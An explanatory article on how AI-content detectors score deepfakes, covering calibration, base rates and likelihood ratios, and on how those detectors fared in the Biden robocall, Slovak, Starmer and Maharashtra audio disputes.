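# How AI-content detectors performed in real election disputes and fraud cases

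## What does a detector's score mean?

AI-content detectors, which computer scientists also call classifiers, are programs that examine a picture, video or recording and estimate how likely it is that someone made or altered it with AI. They are mainly used to find deepfakes, which are files made or altered with AI so that they seem to show something real. Audio deepfakes are often voice clones, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Companies such as Hive and Reality Defender sell detectors as online services, and researchers give others away. Since 2023, journalists, platforms, election authorities, courts and fraud teams have used detectors to check disputed files, often with little time to decide.

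Suppose that four days before a vote, a recording appears in which a candidate seems to discuss how to buy ballots. The candidate calls it a fake, and a reporter uploads it to a detector, which returns "90% likely AI". This score usually doesn't mean that the clip has a 90% chance of being fake, because of both how the software calculates the number and what the number leaves out.

### From labelled files to a score

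To build a detector, developers collect files whose origin they know and label each one real or fake. They run the files through a program that uses many adjustable values to turn each file into a single number. Training gradually changes the values until fakes tend to get high numbers and real files low ones. The developers then freeze the values. When a user uploads a new file, the program does the same calculation, and the result is the score.

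Nobody tells the program which differences to use. It may pick up traces of synthesis, such as an unnaturally smooth sound spectrum, or an incidental difference in how the files were collected. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 36 image detectors, cites earlier work in which apparently high accuracy came from compression artifacts rather than signs of AI generation. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an experimental remedy in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*. They altered one property of real speech at a time and trained a separate small model to recognise each alteration. Since the original and altered files differed only in that property, each model had little else to learn from. With most detectors, users have no such assurance about what produced a score.

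A score therefore measures how closely a file resembles the fakes in one particular collection, and it can mislead when a new file differs from them. In February 2024, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works on video evidence, tested free and low-cost tools and described the results in the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*. A tool trained on AI-generated images, but not on face swaps, rated a screenshot from a deepfake of Vladimir Putin as likely real. A well-known deepfake of Barack Obama came back as "No Deepfake Detected" after they lowered its resolution and cut off part of the clip.

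The percentage means different things in different products. Of the five commercial services that Deshmukh and colleagues tested, three return a number that runs directly from real to fake. TruthScan uses a scale from 0 to 100 and adds a category. Neural Defend returns a label with its confidence in that label, so "90%" beside the word "genuine" means a 10% score for fake. Other tools show results such as "85% human", or only a yes or no. The Columbia Journalism Review's guide *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) gives the example of a photo that comes back "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial". A reporter can't tell from this result which parts of the picture someone altered, or whether the alteration matters.

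### From a score to a verdict

The tool or its user turns a score into a verdict by picking a threshold, the score above which a file counts as AI-made. Many tools use 0.5. A real file that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and an AI-made file that scores below it is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of real files that the tool flags, and the true positive rate is the share of AI-made files that it flags. Measuring either rate requires the ground truth, meaning what each file really is, from a source other than a detector, such as a confession or the original recording.

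Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real files, and raising it does the reverse. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUC and still give many wrong verdicts. On 100 deliberately difficult images assembled by Deshmukh and colleagues, 79 fake and 21 real, Hive's detector had an AUC of 0.900, which means it usually scored fakes higher than real images. But most of the fakes scored below 0.5, so at that threshold it flagged only 24 of the 79, with no false positives. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a worse guide, because a program that called every one of these images fake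 would be 79% accurate without any ability to tell fake from real.

### From a verdict to a probability

A score of 90% means a 90% chance that a file is fake only if the detector is calibrated, which means that nine in ten of the files it scores at 90% are fake. Few users can check this, and research gives them little reason to assume it. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, ran 95 detectors on two sets of videos and compared their confidence on right and wrong answers. For videos that people had filmed at home, mostly on phones, the detectors' average confidence was 0.815 when they were right and 0.798 when they were wrong. Human viewers' confidence on the same set was a better guide to whether they were right, averaging 0.901 for right answers and 0.767 for wrong ones.

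Developers can correct a badly calibrated score if they have labelled examples of the fakes in question. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) found that such a correction worked on every detector in the study, even weak ones. But a correction fitted on familiar fakes failed on unfamiliar generators, and it failed worst on those where the detector was least able to tell real from fake. The reporter with the election clip doesn't know which generator made it, if any did, and so can't tell whether a correction would work.

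Perfect calibration would still leave a gap, because it holds only for a given mix of real and fake files. What's missing is the base rate, the share of fakes among the files that people are checking. The rule for combining it with a detector's verdict is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)**

The prior odds are the odds that the file is fake before anyone runs the detector. The posterior odds are the odds that it is fake after the detector has flagged it. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a fake file than a real one.

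A hypothetical tool catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real files. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, whatever mix of files it checks. Here are its expected results for 10,000 files when 1% are fake and when half are.

| | 1% of files are fake | 50% of files are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes in the pile | 100 | 5,000 |
| Real files in the pile | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
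| Real files flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 15% | about 95% |
| Share of unflagged files that are fake | about 0.1% | about 10% |

The formula gives the same answers. With 1% fakes, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 99, or about 15%. With even odds, the result is 18 to 1, or about 95%. The last row applies when the tool doesn't flag a file. In the second pile, roughly one in ten of the files the tool passed as real is fake.

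The same arithmetic applies to the reporter's 90%. If the developers calibrated the score perfectly on a collection that was half fake, a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds that a file is fake by 9. If only 1% of the files being checked are fake, that score raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, which is about an 8% chance that the file is fake.

In the first pile, a flagged file has an 85% chance of being real, even though the tool flags only 5% of real files. Treating the 5% as the chance that a flagged file is real is a version of what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that in court the expert should supply the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury should supply the prior odds.

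The prior odds that an item is fake are hard to know, but they are tiny when a detector scans everything on a platform. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) ran a detector over about 15 million Twitter profile pictures and classified 7,723 of them, or 0.052%, as AI-generated. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that deepfakes might make up fewer than one in a million videos in realistic conditions. At that rate, the hypothetical tool would raise about 50,000 false alarms for every fake. The 2020 figure may well be out of date, since generators have become far cheaper, but the problem remains wherever fakes are a small minority.

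*Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey of detector reliability, points out that disputed clips differ from videos in general. Most real videos never come under suspicion, so the share of fakes among all videos is a poor guide to the share among disputed ones. For the election clip, the prior probability that it is fake has to come from ordinary reporting on who posted it first, whether the candidate was in that room, and whether a longer version exists. If the hypothetical tool flags the clip, two people can correctly reach different conclusions, with one moving from even odds to a 95% probability that it is fake and the other from one in ten to 67%.

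People may rely on a detector most when they have little other evidence. CJR describes a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on detectors, especially when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks had been inconclusive.

How high the odds need to be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Negroni and colleagues call a file fake only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the starting odds that the file is real, multiplied by the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. If a newsroom starts at even odds and thinks it five times as bad to denounce a real recording as to let a fake pass, it needs a ratio above 5, and the hypothetical tool's 18 is enough. A platform that scans uploads of which 1% are fake, and that treats both errors as equally bad, needs a ratio above 99. The same tool falls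 well short of that, so no single factory setting can suit both the newsroom and the platform.

Running the clip through more detectors helps less than it seems to. Two tools that each have a ratio of 18 together multiply the odds by 324 only if they make their mistakes independently, and detectors trained on similar data can fail on the same files. When Postiglione and colleagues pooled their detectors, accuracy rose from 61% to 87% on a standard benchmark, but only from 54% to 61% on the home videos.

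All of these calculations also assume that the two error rates are known. A vendor may have measured them on clean studio speech in English, while the disputed clip is a noisy phone call in another language. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, a study of forensic voice examination, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector's score belongs in an expert's opinion only if someone has validated and calibrated the detector under conditions like those of the case, including the language, recording channel, compression, length and background noise. If that can't be done, they say the expert should report the recording's origin as inconclusive. Few of the scores that reach the public in an election week could meet that standard for validation and calibration.

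### What else can settle a dispute, and what a case can prove

Real disputes involve four kinds of evidence. Detectors infer a file's origin from its content. Forensic analysts examine the file by several methods, including detectors. A watermark is a signal, usually invisible, that an AI tool places in its own output, as Google's tools do with SynthID. A signed provenance record, such as Content Credentials, is a cryptographically protected account of where a file came from and how it changed. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, compares several of these marking methods. A detector or an analyst can work on any file, but watermarks and signed records help only if someone attached them.

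An analyst's findings need to be read as carefully as a score. Forensic voice examiners normally report a likelihood ratio too, but theirs concerns whether two recordings share a speaker, and a good clone may sound like the same speaker. Malinka and colleagues had a practising examiner work through twenty Czech recordings, four of which were complete fakes from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator. Two of the fakes got ratios of 32.7 and 14.9 in favour of the same speaker, well inside the range for the genuine recordings. The examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic, despite knowing that the set contained fakes. Because this was a small study of one examiner's work, it shows that the failure can happen but does not show how often.

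Individual cases are similarly limited as evidence about detectors. A tool that flagged every file would be right about every famous fake, so a run of successes means little without the same tool's results on real files. Well-known disputes also aren't a random sample. They mattered to somebody powerful or embarrassed somebody, and people tend to submit files that they can't judge for themselves. The sample also leaves out some of the lowest-quality files. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force passes suspicious media from fact-checkers to forensic experts, and *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, reports that some of those experts declined cases because the quality was too low for a reliable result.

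Often nobody can establish whether disputed media is real, because nobody confesses and no original turns up. This problem also affects benchmarks built from real disputes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses media that users of social networks and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, flagged as suspicious in 2024. The researchers traced original sources, read professional fact-checks and looked for signs of manipulation, and they excluded anything they still could not label. To label audio without a traceable source as fake, they required audible signs of fakery and a "fake" verdict from at least two commercial detectors. As they acknowledge, those labels partly depend on the kind of tool they are supposed to test. The circularity can be worse in a newsroom, where the only evidence that a detector was right may be that another detector agreed.

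Finally, detectors change over time. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who works on deepfake detection, explains in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date when new types of data are missing from their training. Vendors then retrain them, often without telling users what has changed. A clip that fooled a detector in January may not fool the June version, so a journalist who reruns a file to check an earlier result may be testing different software under the same name.

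## How did detectors do on the fake Biden robocall?

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters got an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The call used one of Biden's favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", even though voting in the primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was working on a write-in campaign for Biden and knew nothing about the calls.

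The origin of the fake Biden recording is unusually well documented. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, reconstructed events from emails, payment records and an interview. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a political consultant named Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on Saturday morning. The acquaintance generated the voice with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions by 10:13, and Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. A company called Voice Broadcasting then placed 9,581 calls, ending at 7:12 on Sunday evening. The acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician named Paul Carpenter, went public on February 23. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he said in Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). Kramer accepted responsibility three days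 after Carpenter went public.

The White House said on the Monday that Biden hadn't recorded the message, so nobody needed a detector to learn that it was fake. But it was still unclear whether the voice came from AI or a human impressionist and, if it was AI, whose AI had made it.

### The verdicts

The Star's *Deepfake audio of Biden alarms experts in lead-up to US elections* (2024), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported the first two detector results. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) added more for Bloomberg later that week in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*. Pindrop, a voice-security company, published its own analysis, *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, written by its chief executive (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). In March, after the confessions, Tuquero (2024) tried four free tools for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *AI-generated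 audio deepfakes are increasing*. Bloomberg and PolitiFact both got their copies of the recording from the New Hampshire attorney general's office.

| Tool | Who ran it | Date in 2024 | Version of the audio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs classifier | Bloomberg | January 22 | Attorney general's copy | 2% |
| Clarity | Clarity | January 22 | Not stated | More than 80% likely a deepfake |
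| Pindrop | Pindrop | By January 25 | Phone recording, cleaned by Pindrop | Synthetic; 99% likely from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components |
| ElevenLabs classifier | Pindrop, then Bloomberg | By January 27 | Pindrop's cleaned copy | 84% |
| ElevenLabs classifier | Siwei Lyu, University at Buffalo | By January 27 | Not stated | Likely ElevenLabs; no score reported |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | PolitiFact | March 13 | Attorney general's copy | 69.7% likely AI |
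| ElevenLabs classifier | PolitiFact | March 15 | Attorney general's copy | 2%, "very unlikely" |
| AI or Not | PolitiFact | March 15 | Attorney general's copy | "Likely human" |
| PlayHT | PolitiFact | March 15 | Attorney general's copy | Error message |

These scores measure different things. Clarity, AI or Not and DeepFake-O-Meter estimate whether a voice is synthetic. ElevenLabs' product page, *AI Speech Classifier*, describes its classifier's score as the probability that the audio came from the company's own technology. A human impressionist or a clone made with a rival's software should therefore get a low score from it. Pindrop tried to determine both whether the voice was synthetic and whether ElevenLabs' technology made it.

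ElevenLabs' low score and Clarity's 80% were compatible, because ElevenLabs' classifier checks only for audio made with its own software, and the call could have been cloned with another company's. Press coverage at the time missed this. The first Bloomberg story contrasted the two scores and took ElevenLabs' to mean that the call probably hadn't come from cloning software. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice attacks are here to put detection to the real-world test* concluded from the same results that no one knew whether the voice was an actor or AI. The confessions later showed that Clarity was right and that ElevenLabs' classifier had failed to detect a clone made with ElevenLabs' own software.

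Three of the four tools that gave an answer correctly identified the voice as synthetic, and AI or Not was wrong. This is weak evidence about any of the tools, because none of these reports includes a test of the same tools on a genuine phone message from Biden. Tuquero called DeepFake-O-Meter's 69.7% the most accurate of the four results, which is true for this file but is little evidence of how the tool would perform on another.

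Manjeet Rege, an AI researcher at the University of St. Thomas, advised Tuquero's readers to combine several detection methods. If nobody had confessed, a reporter combining PolitiFact's four results would have had one moderate "AI", one "likely human", one "not ours" and an error message. V.S. Subrahmanian, whose group at Northwestern University had just tested 14 audio detectors, said, "You cannot rely on audio deepfake detectors today". Meanwhile, Fortune (2024) reported on January 23 that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, had reviewed the recording and called it a relatively low-quality AI fake.

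### How Pindrop analysed the call

Pindrop gave the fullest explanation of its verdict. It also had the most to gain, since it sells detection to businesses, and its post ends by inviting readers to get in touch. Biometric Update's *Maker confesses to Biden audio deepfakes flagged by Pindrop* called the episode a public-relations success for the company.

Pindrop started with a 39-second clip and filtered out silence, noise and music. It then resampled the speech to 8 kHz, or 8,000 measurements a second, to match the sound of an ordinary phone line. This also kept high-frequency artifacts, which a phone call wouldn't carry, from affecting the analysis. A neural network converted the sound into what Pindrop calls a "fakeprint", a list of numbers meant to preserve the differences between machine and human speech.

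Pindrop scored 155 segments of the clip, each 250 milliseconds long, for "liveness" on a scale from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). A low score therefore indicates fake audio, whereas most detectors give fakes high scores. The scores fell below the threshold of 0.3 after the first two seconds and stayed there until the end.

A run of low scores is more persuasive than one score for the whole file, because a single odd noise can't produce a whole run. But the segments share a speaker, a phone line and a recording device, so they are far from 155 independent tests. Balasubramaniyan also gives no false positive rate for the 0.3 threshold, so outsiders can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

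To identify the product used, Pindrop compared the fakeprint with samples from 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems. ElevenLabs was the best match, and Pindrop put the likelihood at 99% that the call came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". That qualification matters because Pindrop could only match the call to systems already in its collection. Tuquero left it out, reporting a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs, and the FCC, citing Pindrop, also named only ElevenLabs. Pindrop also concluded that the maker had typed in text instead of converting another person's speech, which is consistent with the emailed script.

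The traces were strongest in words with many fricatives, the hissing sounds in "preference" and "difference", and in phrases Biden had probably never spoken, such as the instruction to press two to be removed from the list. They were weak in his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". If that pattern holds in other recordings, a short fake built from a politician's catchphrases would be harder to detect than this call was.

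Pindrop then ran the audio through ElevenLabs' own classifier and got 84%, which Balasubramaniyan presents as validation. Bloomberg got the same figure from the copy that Pindrop had cleaned. This was not a fully independent check, because Pindrop had already settled on ElevenLabs and had chosen how to process the audio. The attorney general's copy scored 2% on the same classifier. Cleaning may have uncovered traces hidden by noise, but heavy filtering can also add artifacts, and Pindrop doesn't report testing a real phone call processed the same way. Carpenter's confession confirmed that Pindrop was right in this case, but it doesn't show how reliable the method is.

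### Why did ElevenLabs' classifier miss ElevenLabs' audio?

Most of the people who tried to explain the 2% blamed the phone line. Carpenter's file passed from a robocall company through the phone network before anyone recorded it at the other end. A conventional phone call sampled 8,000 times a second can't carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz, and much of the energy in sounds like "s" and "f" is higher than that. Phone networks also compress speech, discarding detail that listeners barely notice. A recording made at the receiving end can pick up noise, and saving or sending it may compress it again. A classifier trained on files straight from the generator may depend on the details lost in this process.

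Balasubramaniyan told Murphy and colleagues that only recordings of the call were available for immediate analysis, and that they lacked some metadata and made some frequencies harder to detect. A moderator in ElevenLabs' support channel had written that the classifier can't recognise the company's audio unless it gets the raw file. Lyu cited file compression, among other factors. ElevenLabs itself told Bloomberg that it couldn't comment on specific incidents, and didn't reply to PolitiFact.

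The moderator's explanation fits poorly with the accuracy figures ElevenLabs published when it launched the classifier in 2023. The company reported accuracy above 99% on unmodified files and above 90% on files that had been compressed with a codec or had echo added. It warned that accuracy falls with further processing, but someone who read only the headline figures could reasonably have expected the tool to work on a phone recording.

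Cleaning a recording can't restore frequencies that a phone line has removed. If the cleaned copy scored 84% because the classifier detected traces of the generator, then enough of those traces had survived the call, and noise or silence was masking them. But as Tuquero noted, nobody outside Pindrop knows whether the company started from the same file as the journalists. Lyu's result, from a third run of the same classifier, came without a score or a description of his copy.

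Kramer's response to an FCC subpoena included the audio files that he and Carpenter had exchanged before any phone company carried them. Running the classifier on those originals and then on phone recordings of them would show how much phone transmission contributed to the miss. None of the published accounts describes such a comparison, so the phone explanation is probably right but untested.

AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, also blamed noise for his tool's "likely human" result. He added that AI "was only confirmed when the creator of the recording admitted to it". The admission did settle the matter, but Clarity, Pindrop and Farid had all called the recording AI a month before it. Such misses are hard to fix. NPR ran a separate test that spring and told AI or Not which generator it had used. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the company's revised model caught most of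 NPR's fake clips but also flagged more real voices as AI.

Even on clean files, a 2% score from ElevenLabs' classifier is weaker evidence than it seems. ElevenLabs' later documentation, *AI speech classifier*, lists 99% precision (the share of its flags that are right) and 80% recall (its true positive rate), so the tool misses one ElevenLabs file in five. If it almost never flags other audio, a failure to flag a file divides the odds that ElevenLabs made it by about five, which would turn even odds into roughly a 17% chance. Phone audio would presumably raise the miss rate and weaken the evidence further. On another version of the page, ElevenLabs warns that the classifier doesn't reliably recognise speech from its newer v3 model.

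### How investigators found Kramer

Joan Donovan, a media scholar at Boston University, told Bloomberg on the first day that the source would be especially hard to find because phone messages don't leave the same digital trail as online posts. Carpenter later declared that Kramer had told him the call couldn't be traced because the caller ID was faked.

Investigators traced the robocall in about two weeks. They used a traceback, in which each phone company checks its records to see which company handed it the call, back to the first company in the chain. This led them to a Texas provider, Lingo Telecom, and then to its customer, Life Corporation. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) named both companies on February 6. The FCC's order cites Life's subpoena response, dated the next day, as its source that Kramer was the client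 behind the calls. Going by that date, the phone records had led investigators to Kramer 16 days before Carpenter spoke to reporters.

The attorney general's office didn't rely on detector findings in that announcement. It wrote that it could not confirm media reports that someone had used ElevenLabs' software, although Pindrop had published its 99% figure 12 days earlier.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. A violation of the law it applied doesn't depend on what a call contains, so the FCC didn't have to prove that the voice was synthetic. The order cites the White House press secretary to show that Biden hadn't recorded the message. Pindrop's analysis appears in a footnote about which software Carpenter used, alongside what he told NBC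 News. Lingo settled separately for $1 million.

The criminal trial, in June 2025, didn't depend on the audio either, since Kramer testified that he had paid for the recording, as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee hadn't sanctioned it. They also said he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden hadn't declared himself a candidate in that primary. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reported that the jury cleared him of all 11 felony counts of voter suppression and all 11 counts of impersonating a candidate.

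Kramer lost a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, mainly because he never turned up. In the *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), the magistrate judge relied on his default, his acknowledgement that he commissioned the calls, and the FCC's findings. The court awarded the voters $22,500 in November 2025. Kramer said he wouldn't pay that or the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

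Pindrop's work may have had more effect on ElevenLabs than on any court. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings that week, investigated, and suspended the account of the user who made the clip. ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning, so it could identify customers without relying on its classifier. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether ElevenLabs had passed the user's details to New Hampshire.

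## What happened when fact-checkers tested leaked political recordings and images?

Paul Carpenter's confession showed which verdicts on the Biden robocall were right. Usually nobody confesses, and fact-checkers have had to publish verdicts on leaked political recordings without being sure whether they were real. Some of those recordings remain unexplained.

### The Slovak recording

On September 28, 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to plot with the journalist Monika Tódová to rig the vote. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), the recording lasted two minutes and 13 seconds, and the voices discussed buying Roma votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists. The video showed only a still image of the pair, with subtitles, and the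 sound was poor. Both denied that the conversation had happened.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced how the recording spread in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. According to its metadata, the file was created after 10 that morning. At 12:05 pm Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha". Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about 3 pm. The news agency AFP, which checks Slovak posts for Facebook's owner, Meta, started work at 3:45 pm and published its finding shortly before 10 pm. The recording drew more than 100,000 views, about half of them through Marček's posts.

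AFP's check took about six hours. Robert Barca, who did it, told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio. He instead consulted experts on technology, social platforms and covert foreign interference, and pointed readers to moments where the intonation sounded unnatural. An Interior Ministry unit that deals with foreign interference reached the same conclusion as AFP from the odd tempo of the speech, and also looked into who had posted the file. AFP warned readers that no tool could identify AI content with certainty (quoted in ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA*, 2023).

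The recording was very probably fake, but the evidence is less clear than later retellings suggest. The two denials are weak evidence on their own, since people who had planned a fraud would also deny it. The pauses and unfinished sentences that The Dial describes also occur in real conversations, but the wrong intonation is stronger evidence. It's even harder to tell how someone made the file. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst who also judged it inauthentic, couldn't tell whether its maker had used AI to change the voices in an existing recording or had generated the speech from scratch.

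Kőváry Sólymos's search for the recording's source ended at "Gabika Ha", a private Telegram account. Such an account offers no trail like the phone companies' records that led investigators to the man behind the Biden robocall. Harabin told Kőváry Sólymos that he didn't remember sharing the recording. Tódová filed a criminal complaint and testified on March 6, 2024, according to an update to Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023), which still listed the maker as unknown.

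Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, a former prime minister friendlier to Russia, and the case became famous as the first election swung by a deepfake. The Dial made that claim in a subheading but conceded in the article that nobody can gauge the effect. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, dispute the claim. Much of the surprise at the result came from exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead, and they argue that Fico's supporters, who tended to distrust pollsters, were less willing to answer them. Before the vote, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Russian feeling in the country also long predated the campaign.

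These arguments explain how Fico could have won without the recording, but they don't show that it had no effect. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording drew disenchanted voters to the polls, though it calls its analysis speculative for lack of data. Nobody on either side has compared the votes of people who heard the recording with those of similar people who didn't.

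### The Keir Starmer clips

Ten days after the Slovak recording appeared, an anonymous X account posted 25 seconds of audio in which Keir Starmer, then leader of Britain's opposition Labour Party, seemed to swear repeatedly at a member of staff. It was the opening day of the party's conference in Liverpool. In a second clip from the same account, a similar voice complained about the city. The account claimed that a sound engineer had vouched for the swearing clip, which had more than 1.4 million views when The Record reported on it in *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear*.

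The published verdicts differed in certainty. The Record reported that private-sector and British government analysts had found the swearing clip to be AI-generated. Experts told The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet, that the Liverpool clip was likely AI. The fact-checking charity Full Fact was more cautious. The day after the swearing clip appeared, AI News' *An alleged deepfake of UK opposition leader Keir Starmer shows the dangers* (2023) quoted the charity as unable to validate the recording "one way or the other". Two days later, in *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* (2023), Full Fact found no evidence that the clip was genuine and said it might be AI-generated, "but we don't know that for sure".

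Full Fact gave its reasons when the Liverpool clip recirculated, in *Likely AI deepfake supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates Liverpool*. The clip had no identifiable background noise and mentioned no specific names. Either would have given a reporter something to check, such as whether Starmer had been in that place or whether the person he named remembered the conversation. With only a voice to examine, Full Fact couldn't rule out clever editing or a human impersonator. A detector might help establish whether the voice was AI-generated, but a low score wouldn't prove the recording genuine, because the speaker could still be an impersonator.

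At a fact-checkers' conference in June 2024, Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, said his team could consult experts, run detectors and still be unable to say with authority whether audio was synthetic, Rappler's *AI biggest challenge of fact-checking elections around the world* (2024) reported. He called the resulting ambiguity a real challenge.

In its fact-checking for Facebook, Full Fact rated the Liverpool clip false because there was no evidence that the recording was genuine, according to its article *No evidence old audio clip supposedly of Keir Starmer*. This puts the burden of proof on whoever posts a recording, which seems fair when an anonymous account with a record of unsupported claims supplies no source. Conservative MPs, who stood to gain if the swearing clip was genuine, also told Full Fact that it was fake, although they may not have had direct knowledge. The weakness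 of requiring such proof is that a real recording from a frightened whistleblower could also be anonymous, short and without a traceable source.

The headlines became stronger than the evidence justified. Full Fact later published *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool*, but the article still based its "false" rating on a lack of evidence that the recording was real. Nobody has publicly admitted making either clip.

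### The Maharashtra voice notes

Detectors played a much larger part in an Indian dispute a year later. Late on November 19, 2024, hours before the state of Maharashtra voted for a new assembly, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, posted four audio clips on X. People in the clips seemed to discuss turning bitcoin from a 2018 fraud case into campaign cash. The BJP attributed the voices to two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, a senior police officer named Amitabh Gupta, and an audit-firm employee named Gaurav Mehta. Sule and Patole said the voices weren't theirs.

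The allegations came from Ravindranath Patil, a former police officer who had been arrested in the cryptocurrency case. He claimed Mehta had sent him ten voice notes on Signal, according to The Week's *ED records statement of audit company employee in Bitcoin scam* (2024).

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU), which tests suspicious media for a group of Indian fact-checkers, ran the clips through four detection services, and its member newsrooms published the results on voting day. *Audio clips of Sule & Patole shared by BJP likely AI-generated* (Baruah, 2024) gives the fullest account, and *Supriya Sule and Nana Patole involved in alleged Bitcoin scam* (Alam, 2024) adds the missing Hiya score for Patole. Hiya scores how closely a voice matches live human speech, so a low score suggests AI.

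| Supposed speaker and listener | Hiya: match with live human speech | TrueMedia: evidence of manipulation | Hive | DeepFake-O-Meter: likelihood of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sule to Mehta | 3% | Substantial | Probably AI | 77.7% to 100% from five classifiers |
| Mehta to Gupta | 14% | Substantial | Probably AI | Not reported |
| Gupta to Mehta | 4% | Substantial | Probably AI | Not reported |
| Patole to Gupta | 71% | Little, or uncertain | Not reported | Not reported |

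The Patole clip is only five seconds long. In it, a man asks Gupta about money he had requested the day before. The newsrooms had much the same results for the clip but handled them differently. Vasudha (2024), in *As Maharashtra Witnesses Political Row Over 'Bitcoin Exposé', Here's What We Found*, called it inconclusive. BOOM (2024) reported that TrueMedia had found little evidence of manipulation in the clip, but BOOM's overall verdict was that the party's voice notes were fake and AI-generated. NDTV's *Did BJP Share Fake Audio Clip Of Supriya Sule?* reported that detection tools had found all four clips artificial, which contradicts the DAU's results for the Patole clip.

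Vasudha's label fits the evidence best. The DAU thought the clip might be too short for the tools, or that the tools had too little training in Marathi, the state's main language. Those are reasons to ignore the result, so the voice could be a clone that the tools missed, an impersonator, or Patole himself. The other three clips, rather than the detector results, make Patole less likely, because someone who supplied three fakes would probably not have added a genuine recording.

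Fact-checkers also compared the voices by ear, with conflicting results. BOOM played the clips beside published interviews and found that none of the voices matched. Ajit Pawar, Sule's cousin and political rival, said he recognised her voice. Dimplify, which analysed the Sule clip with AI models, agreed with the fact-checkers that it was AI-made, but found that the audio matched Sule's voice and tone. Its *Results Summary* therefore attributes the clip mostly to voice conversion, a technique that makes one person's speech sound like another's. People who already knew the allegation were poorly placed to judge the resemblance. Odd pronunciations are more useful evidence because other listeners can check them. Baruah and Alam both noted that the supposed Gupta mispronounced common Indian names such as "Lakshmi".

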